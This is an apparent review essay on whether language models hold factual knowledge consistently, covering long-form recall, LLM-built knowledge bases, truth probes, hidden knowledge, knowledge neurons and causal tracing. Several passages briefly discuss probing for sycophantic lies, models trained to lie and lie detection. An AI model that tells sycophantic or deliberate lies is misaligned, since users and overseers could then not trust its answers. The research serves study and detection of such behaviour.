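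Load also can't easily explain facts that a model got right only in the long answer. There may be quite a few. If short answers were five points more accurate than long ones and the formats disagreed on 25 percent of facts, 15 percent would be right only in the short answer and 10 percent only in the long one. The several-stores view predicts both kinds of mismatch, but grading errors and clues in the long query would also produce them. Asking the same five questions in a different order would help separate these explanations. If moving a fact from fifth place to first usually restored the right answer, the model must have had that fact available when writing at length.

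### Do both answers use the same circuit?

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also looked inside four small Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each model they chose 30 facts that it got right in both formats and 30 that it got right in only one, leaving out facts that it got wrong twice. They found a circuit for every token of each answer by switching off components, then matched the tokens of the short answer to similar tokens in the long one. One of their measures of overlap divides the number of components that the two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

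$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_{\text{short}} \cap C_{\text{long}}|}{|C_{\text{short}} \cup C_{\text{long}}|}$$

The overlap averaged 0.316 when both answers were right and 0.272 when only one was. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on six similarity measures to predict which of the two groups a fact belonged to. Its accuracy is given as 78 percent in the paper's abstract and conclusion but 76 percent in the results section. Guessing would give 50 percent. The most useful measure was how similar the attention heads' importance rankings were between the two formats.

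They take this as evidence that consistent answers come from overlapping pathways and inconsistent answers from different ones. But when only one answer is right, the model has usually written different words in the two formats. Producing different words may well take different components, even if both answers draw on the same stored facts. The mismatch could therefore be causing the lower overlap, in which case the overlap isn't evidence of what caused the mismatch. The classifier also isn't much use for predicting mismatches in practice, because it needs both answers, and anyone who has both can simply compare them.

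The low overlap for facts that the model got right twice is more interesting. The two circuits shared under a third of their components, as one would expect if the model had several stores of facts. But some components in the long answer's circuit presumably track which part of the query comes next and have nothing to do with the fact. There is also no baseline, such as the overlap between two short wordings of the same question. If that overlap were 0.9, then 0.316 would be strong evidence that long answers work differently, but if it were 0.35, then 0.316 would be hardly any evidence.

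### Writing out everything a model has to say

SLAQ covers only facts that someone chose to ask about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took all but the first topic from the model's own answers. They asked GPT-4o-mini to list everything it could about the engineer Vannevar Bush, in the form of triples. They then had the model identify the named people, places and things in its answer, asked about each of those, and continued this way for ten rounds. The result, GPTKB, has 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities and cost $3,500 to make.

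Some of these triples conflict. GPTKB has separate entries for "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and other versions of the name, and three of them give the river's length as 1,094 kilometres while two give 1,091. The small change in wording may have caused the difference, but the model's output also varied when the prompt stayed the same. When Hu and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, the model usually returned either about 21 triples or about 38, and the shorter lists overlapped with one another by only 67 percent on average. The model may also have learned both lengths from sources that disagree.

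Marriages look much worse. Only 8,000 of 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse belong to pairs in which each person's entry names the other. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collection built from the larger GPT-4.1. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 percent of the spouse triples in that collection had a matching triple in the other direction. A missing match is an omission rather than a contradiction, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 one-sided marriages. It gave the expected spouse 9 times, gave no answer 13 times and made something up the other 78 times.

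The paper concludes that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, but its test required the model to produce a name, which is a different task. The result looks more like models' trouble with reverse questions. If someone is known mainly as a famous person's spouse, the model may have little else to connect the name to. Still, the model's answers in one direction often didn't fit its answers in the other, so missing facts don't fully explain the result.

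Some of the apparent incoherence comes from how the researchers collected the triples. In GPTKB v1.5, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has a wife, Eliza, whose entry describes the historical person. The crawl passed only her name to the next prompt, which therefore didn't indicate that the question was about a character. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) added a short description of each entity to the prompt and checked each new name against existing entries. People who checked 200 of the resulting triples judged 94.5 percent to be true. A language model checker rated 92.8 percent true with the descriptions and 80 percent without them.

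In a companion paper, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), the same researchers say that duplicates and mix-ups occur because language models have no native representation of entities. The evidence doesn't establish this, since a crawl that passes on bare names would mix up entities even if the model kept them apart. The cleaner collection doesn't show that the model is consistent either. Some of the collection's consistency comes from the procedure that merged its entries, and Hu and colleagues don't count the contradictions that remain.

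If a model has a fixed store of facts, a crawl confined to one topic should eventually run out. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this on ancient Babylon in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*. With English prompts, GPT-4.1-mini finished all ten runs, with about 1,670 entities each. Any two runs shared only about a third of their combined entities by exact name, though more than half had a close match in meaning. With Italian, German or French prompts, the same model was still running after 96 hours, adding entries such as "Elam's government during the Babylonian period" after "Elam's government". By then, Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples, most of them invented. The unfinished runs fit the view that models build facts on demand better than the view that they hold a fixed store. The finished runs fit a fixed store better, although restricting the prompts to one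 topic may also have helped to end them.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) moved from triples to prose. They had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of claims. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, the evidence supported 68.4 percent of claims, contradicted 1.2 percent and left 30.5 percent undecided. A later paper on the project, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), describes a model's main failure as "silence, not error". That phrase doesn't fit the undecided claims well, because the model did assert them and Wikipedia lacked the information to settle them. They could be true, or made up and too obscure for Wikipedia to contradict.

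Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4 percent with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which is more than 21 points higher. The two tests cover different facts, so the gap can't show that the model loses facts when it writes prose. In their smaller but more relevant experiment on 500 articles, the share of supported claims rose from 89.5 to 93 percent when the model listed facts about a subject before writing the article. Short-form recall may help free writing a little, but the list included only facts that the model gave a confidence of at least 0.75, so the articles may simply have made safer claims.

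### Producing an answer and judging one

A model can also judge an answer that it would not have produced. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) first defines consistency as a model's endorsement of its own answers, which *BeHonest* later tested. By that definition, a model that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent, and the paper then refines it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models may be able to generate impressive text and images without a matching ability to understand them. Later work on facts has mostly found the opposite, that models judge answers better than they produce them.

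*RankAlign* (2025) argues that a model's production and judgement should agree about all the candidate answers, including ones it would never give. But comparing the two takes care when a question has several right answers because, as *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out, these compete for probability when a model produces an answer. For example, a model asked to name a city in France can assign a 90 percent probability to each of Paris and Lyon being correct, but it can't give both a 90 percent chance of being its answer.

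Judging an answer should be easier than producing one, even when a question has only one right answer and the model has only one store of facts. Suppose a model scores candidate answers and, when comparing the right answer with any particular wrong one, scores the right one higher 95 percent of the time. To produce the right answer, it has to score that answer above every alternative. With 100 alternatives and independent comparisons, the chance is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Real comparisons aren't independent, so the drop would be smaller, but a large gap between judging and producing isn't by itself evidence of two stores.

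In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text only stated each fact. The researchers then tested whether the models could name the cure, accept the right one and reject a wrong one. Every model learned to judge a fact before it could reliably produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off. A single store of facts could explain both results, since a model can judge a fact from a weaker trace than it needs to produce it.

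They found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, which they asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For facts with little coverage, the models could neither produce nor judge the answer. With more coverage they could judge it, and with still more they could produce it too. But judging a number may require only a rough estimate of it. For example, a model that has stored only the rough level of the stock market in 2005 can still reject a price that is far too high.

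After a model had learned an invented fact, Davidson and colleagues trained it on the same sentences with a new answer. The model then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked about each, it often accepted both. Accepting both would be inconsistent for a relation that allows only one answer, such as a country's capital, but a disease can have two cures, and nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer had become false.

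A single store could produce that inconsistency if it held both answers and ranked the new one first. The model would produce only the top answer but endorse any answer that scored high enough. The old answer should then still rank well above other wrong answers when the model is about to answer. If it ranked no higher than they did but the model still endorsed it, production and judgement would seem to draw on different information.

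## Do probes find knowledge that the answers do not show?

When a model produces or judges an answer, researchers see only its output. Truth probes instead use the model's hidden states to estimate whether a statement is true, and they are often more accurate than the model's own answers. This suggests that the model has knowledge its answers don't show.

### How a linear truth probe works

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on four open-weight models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each statement through the model and saved the hidden state at the full stop, which can contain information from the whole sentence. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave them a vector of 4,096 numbers per statement at each of the 32 layers.

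They set aside 30 percent of the statements for testing. At each layer, they averaged the training vectors to get $\mu$, then searched for a vector $w$ that made the following formula match the training labels as closely as possible:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state for one statement. If $w \cdot (h - \mu)$ is 2, the probe gives the statement an 88 percent chance of being true, and if it is −2, a 12 percent chance. Training adjusts $w$ in small steps to raise this probability for true statements and lower it for false ones. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because the probability depends only on how far the hidden state lies along it.

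Poulis and colleagues then scored the test statements and computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0. Only the test statements count as evidence, because a probe with 4,096 adjustable numbers could fit the labels of its 1,116 training statements perfectly even if those labels were random.

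### Ranking the answers to one question

A probe can classify statements well without picking up the facts. Gekhman and colleagues point out that it may instead detect the model's uncertainty, and that a model can know an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Their measure of knowledge, $K$, therefore compares only answers to the same question. It is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one is ranked higher.

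Suppose a question about a novel's author has two correct candidates (the author's full name and surname) and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate. If the model's token probabilities rank the surname first, the three wrong names next and the full name last, three pairs are in the right order and $K$ is 0.5. If a probe ranks both correct candidates above all the wrong ones, all six pairs are in the right order and $K$ is 1.

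Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and they tried three. The first is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second adjusts that probability for length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the option "correct" when it is shown the question with a candidate answer and asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use hidden states, and theirs came from a linear probe. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external one.

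They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and they added the dataset's reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. They trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Using both answers to the same question matters because a probe trained on right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others might only learn which questions the model finds easy.

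One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
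| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gets a perfect score here, which Gekhman and colleagues count as full knowledge of the fact. But $K$ depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, so it can be perfect even when those scores are low or close together. The probe scored "Volvo" just 0.015 above "BMW Group", and it gave every candidate, including "Volvo Buses", less than an even chance of being correct.

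Across the three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best external score. This gap is relative, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 percent. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. The probe had the higher $K$ for every model and every type of question, and P(True) was always the best external score. Llama's gap was small because P(True) recovered much of what its generation probabilities missed. So Llama can express much of its "hidden" knowledge if someone shows it the answer and asks whether it is correct.

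### Correct answers that the model never gives

In 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The paper reports that in 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never generated that answer. In 7.2 percent of questions, the model generated no correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent, but the probe ordered every pair correctly.

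The condition on probability can't explain much of the difference between these figures. An answer with a 1 percent probability has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. More likely, the 9 percent includes questions where the model gave the right answer in different words, as when it answered "Volvo" for "Volvo Buses".

Luck can't explain much of the result either. Judging by the number of answers the researchers graded, a typical question about a spouse had more than 200 different candidates, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 0.5 percent of the time. The 7.2 percent of questions are about 13 percent of the questions for which the model never produced a correct answer.

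But the reference answer is also the only candidate that didn't come from the model, and it is always a real name in the dataset's own spelling. The correct answers in the probe's training set also matched the dataset's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. The probe may therefore have learned to favour clean, conventional names. A good control would be to add the real author of a different book, whom the model had never suggested, and see how often the probe ranked that name first.

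When the candidates were only answers that the model had generated, picking the one the probe scored highest also raised average accuracy, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Picking the one with the highest generation probability raised it to 22.3 percent. With the reference answer added to the candidates, accuracy with the probe reached 32 percent. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$, but its accuracy rose by only one point without the added answers, so a better ranking of all the candidates doesn't necessarily put a correct one at the top.

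The probe reads hidden states that the model computes after the candidate answer appears in the text. Those states don't exist when the model tries to answer the question by itself. It may recognise "Volvo Buses" when it sees the name, even if nothing in its hidden states for the question alone indicates that answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model has the right answer available and withholds it, as the word "hidden" may suggest. The result is closer to the gap between judging an answer and producing one, which a single store of facts can also create.

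### How much of the advantage comes from training the probe?

An older study, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), found several reasons why probes and answers disagree. It compared them in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open-weight models, on three sets of questions with two possible answers each: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (factual claims to label true or false). The table gives the percentage correct.

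| Questions | Model | Prompting | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues divide the disagreements into three types. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In deception, the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, though the term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and prompting on others. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Deception was common only on the CREAK dataset, where prompting did no better than chance. The models' confident errors there may only reflect a bad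 prompt, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK.

They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that the probes' probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. Suppose a model gives true claims a 92 percent probability of being true and false claims 88 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it will label everything "true" and score 50 percent on a test where half the claims are true. Anyone with a few labelled examples could move the cut-off to 90 percent and label every claim correctly, without adding any knowledge about the claims.

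Calibration of this kind can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. They compared answers to the same question, so shifting or stretching all the scores would leave the order, and therefore $K$, unchanged. But their probe had the advantage of learning from 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types as the test questions, while P(True) used one prompt and no examples. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and testing three external scores can't establish that. Adding a few worked examples to the P(True) prompt might close some of the gap.

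Liu and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL further on correct answers, so that the model itself had access to labels, as the probe did. Prompting the retrained model scored 6.9 points higher than probing the original on SciQ and 4 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. The further training may have taught the model some facts as well as the task. Still, much of the probe's apparent advantage over the model's answers may have come from the labels rather than the hidden states.

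Even without extra training, asking a model whether its own statements are truthful can be a hard lie-detection method to outperform. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that this method had an average AUROC of 0.82 and worked even for lies that it had trained the models to tell.

The gains from combining the two methods were small, at most 1.9 points over the probe alone, and they also have more than one possible explanation. Liu and colleagues take them as a sign that probes and answers depend on different prediction pathways, which would suit the several-stores view. But averaging two noisy readings of a single store also helps if their errors differ.

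### Could the probe be reading the wording?

A probe might also succeed because true and false statements in the dataset use different words. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they train a similar classifier on something that shouldn't contain the knowledge, or train the same probe on meaningless labels. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, did both in a small study of Gemma 3 4B. The probe separated coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and other puzzles with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79. Classifiers that used only the statement's words or length reached at most 0.54, and the probe scored far higher than it typically would with shuffled labels.

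The model's own answers reached only 0.67, but that comparison is unfair to the model. It had to choose among four labels, and it called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Lee also notes that every coherent statement was written as a counterpart to an incoherent one, which the controls may not have corrected for. With 85 statements from 17 puzzles, the probe could have learned something about how Lee writes counterparts.

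*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies a wording control to a set of truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. On most of their datasets, a classifier given only the words did little better than chance, which suggests that wording alone does not explain the probes' accuracy there. The control is more informative when a probe is trained on one kind of statement and tested on another. A word-only classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another misclassified every statement that one number is smaller than another, presumably because word patterns that go with "true" in one dataset go with "false" in the other.

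The published probe for Llama 2 13B got 7 percent right on the same transfer, so it may have learned little more than word patterns. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version got 55 percent right. Wording alone would give 0 percent, so this score suggests that the larger model's probe picked up at least some information about truth, mixed with information about wording, even though 55 percent looks like guessing.

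### Does the same direction work for other statements?

If a probe reads a general signal for truth, it should work on statements unlike those it was trained on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two earlier probing methods on a model that the shorter *Still no lie detector for LLMs* identifies as LLaMA 30B. They found that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For example, a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" couldn't classify sentences containing "not". They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs.

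*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe works on both plain and negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues found that it also depends on the layer. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, their probe classified almost all plain statements about cities correctly and almost all negated ones incorrectly. By the middle layers, it classified both kinds well. In the early layers, the probe may have been detecting whether the two place names go together, which gives the right answer for "Paris is in France" and the wrong one for "Paris is not in Australia". The model seems to combine that association with the "not" only in later layers.

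Probes transferred less well to harder statements. A probe trained on statements about which of two cities are in a country got an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements that required counting over five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements got 0.82, so the hidden states contained usable information, but along a different direction. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic, by contrast, transferred well to simple facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. The model is unlikely to store sums and city locations in the same place, so a shared truth direction is better evidence that it represents judgments of truth in a common format than that it has a common store of facts.

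Adding an instruction to the prompt also changed the directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. But different wordings of the instruction gave very similar directions. Perhaps prompting the model for a verdict makes it compute one in a particular form.

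Angles between directions can mislead, however. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that the ordinary measure of angle explained only 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred. Hidden states hardly vary in most of their thousands of dimensions, so differences between two probes in those dimensions barely affect their scores. A measure that takes this into account explained 98 percent. Failures to transfer are therefore stronger evidence than right angles. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports such failures after superficial changes in how a statement was presented, across several probing methods and model families, and even for models that usually answer correctly. It concludes that the models' knowledge itself is brittle.

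Ying and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to transfer, a general truth direction may still exist that the probe didn't find. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But they failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, and also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

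The success of the joint probe is weaker evidence for a general signal than it appears. Suppose that $w_A$ reads truth in one domain and $w_B$ in another, and that hidden states from each domain barely vary along the other's direction. The sum $w_A + w_B$ would then work in both domains:

$$(w_A + w_B) \cdot h = w_A \cdot h + w_B \cdot h$$

The second term is nearly constant in domain A and doesn't affect the ranking there, and the same is true of the first term in domain B. The combined direction would look general even though the model had two separate signals. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be such a combination. Training on every domain except one and testing on the one left out would be more informative. When they trained on four of the truth types and tested on sycophantic lies, the AUROC was 0.62. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base model, before the training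 that turns it into a chat assistant, so that training seems to have made the signals more distinct.

The model may also have no information about some statements, but a probe with two labels must still classify them as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing probing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

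### Truth directions during a conversation

A direction can also stop working partway through a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions, each followed by a right or wrong answer. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 to 11.8 percent, and the probe began scoring the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

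When the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, they found a direction that tracked the facts in both settings. The probe clearly found information that the answers didn't show, although in the opposite-day examples the prompt had asked the model for false answers.

The improved probe was also tested on two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model makes spiritual claims about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe kept working on general science questions but gave reversed results on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed similarly. In the chakra conversation, the model's accuracy fell from 77.8 percent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions.

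Another model had written the chakra conversation, and Gemma only had to read it as if it were its own. A story that was clearly fiction had much less effect. When the text had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role and doubt that its knowledge has changed.

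The built-on-demand view predicts these results for questions close to the conversation's topic. General facts hold up much better, which suggests that the model has a default to return to for those. The flipped scores also don't prove that the original verdict is gone. On opposite day, the first probe flipped, but another direction still tracked the facts. A probe trained on the chakra conversation might also find such a direction. It would have to work on new conversations too, because otherwise it might only have learned to reverse its scores whenever chakras come up.

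### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can find information that the model does not use to produce its answer. In that case the hidden states contain a record of the truth but not a causal world model. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction the probe found to the model's internal activity and checking whether its answers change.

Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along truth directions on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type and measured how steering changed the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's. Directions specific to one domain raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. The specific directions helped most when the model already gave the right answer a much higher probability,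 and did almost nothing when the wrong answer was more probable. So some truth directions do affect what the model writes, but steering along them mostly reinforced knowledge that the answers already showed.

Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering led a model to correct answers it had previously missed. This is better evidence that a model can use hidden knowledge, provided that the steering corrects more answers than it spoils. The effect may also depend on when researchers apply the steering. In some of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, steering in the same direction had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

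Researchers could test the cases that Gekhman and colleagues describe by steering a model on questions where the probe ranks the right answer first but the model never produces it. If the model then produced that answer without a hint, and steering equally strongly in a random direction had no such effect, the fact must have been available to the model without anyone supplying the answer. If steering only made the model more likely to accept the answer once it was in the text, the probe would have detected an ability to recognise the fact, which may be all that the model has.

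## Where in the weights is a fact stored, and do the ways of finding it agree?

Probes read hidden states, but a lasting store of facts would have to be in the weights. Researchers have mostly looked for it in the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters.

### Feed-forward blocks as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each feed-forward block is a collection of memories, each with a key and a value. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

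$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of memory $i$, and $f$ is a function that typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is the activation of one neuron and measures how well the input matches that neuron's key. The block multiplies each value by its activation and adds up the results.

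Suppose a block with just three neurons processes the text "The capital of Ireland is" (the numbers here are invented). If the input's products with the three keys are 3, 1 and −2, the activations are 3, 1 and 0. Per unit of activation, the first value adds 2 to the score of "Dublin" and 0.5 to the score of "Cork", and the second adds 1 to both. The block therefore adds 7 to Dublin's score and 2.5 to Cork's. If nothing else affected the scores, Dublin would be about 90 times as probable as Cork.

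This formula describes any feed-forward block, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that the block stores facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the formula. Evidence that the block stores facts has to come from what the keys respond to and what the values do.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they found the 25 sentence openings that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key, though a pattern needed to occur in only three of the 25. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows.

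In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of its key's strongest example up to 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance. But the patterns that activate the keys are much broader than single facts, and a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the block's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it. So if these blocks do hold facts, a fact is probably more like a sum of many small contributions than a single stored entry.

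### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank:

$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

$P$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation. The integral adds up the changes in $P$ as the activation rises from zero to normal while the other neurons stay as they are, so it equals $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching off that neuron alone. Like other methods that switch off one component at a time, this can miss backup copies of the fact.

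For each fact, the researchers kept the neurons that scored highly for most phrasings of the sentence. They adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five neurons per fact, ending at 4.13. So facts seem to depend on so few neurons partly because of how the researchers set the cut-off. They also assumed that all phrasings of a fact share its true knowledge neurons, and discarded neurons that only a few phrasings used. If BERT kept separate records for separate phrasings, this procedure would have removed the evidence of them.

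The neurons they found do have some connection to the facts. The two for Ireland's capital were most active for sentences that called Dublin the capital, and much less active for sentences that mentioned Dublin and Ireland in other ways. But switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by only 29 percent on average, so much of what produces the answer must be elsewhere.

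In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't grammatically plural but tends to come before plural nouns. Interventions on such neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect determiner. For facts, they cite success rates of 1.7 to 47.9 percent for edits to knowledge neurons. They conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

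That is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge", since a pattern that makes "Dublin" likely after "the capital of Ireland is" could be how a model stores the fact. The low success rates are also ambiguous, because a fact stored in several places would survive the loss of one. But the grammar results show that the search can also find a few neurons for regularities unrelated to facts, so finding a few for a fact is weak evidence that those neurons store it.

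### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues examined only the position where the answer appears. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked at every position and layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, has four steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", save every hidden state and record the probability of "Seattle".
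2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one hidden state with the version saved in step 1, and let the model compute the rest as usual.
4. Measure how much of Seattle's probability comes back, then do the same for the other hidden states.

The effect of a hidden state $h$ is

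$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

In one example with the larger GPT-J, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.4, that state's effect would be 0.399, or 43 percent of the drop.

Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They propose that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up the subject's properties at its last token, and attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

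The experiment shows that information needed for the answer passes through these states, but not that the nearby weights store the fact, because a hidden state also contains whatever earlier layers have added. Restoring all the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer would recover "Seattle" completely, since that removes the noise, but those vectors identify the tower and don't store its location. Similarly, a large effect in layer 15 might mean that the model has identified the subject of the prompt but hasn't yet retrieved its location.

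In a follow-up experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the feed-forward blocks at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept theirs. So the middle feed-forward blocks are essential, but they could be identifying the subject, with the city coming from weights elsewhere.

Dai and colleagues found most of their "knowledge neurons" in BERT's top layers, whereas tracing points to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from examining different positions in different models. A model could look up a fact in its middle layers and use neurons near the top to produce the answer, in which case many knowledge neurons wouldn't store the fact.

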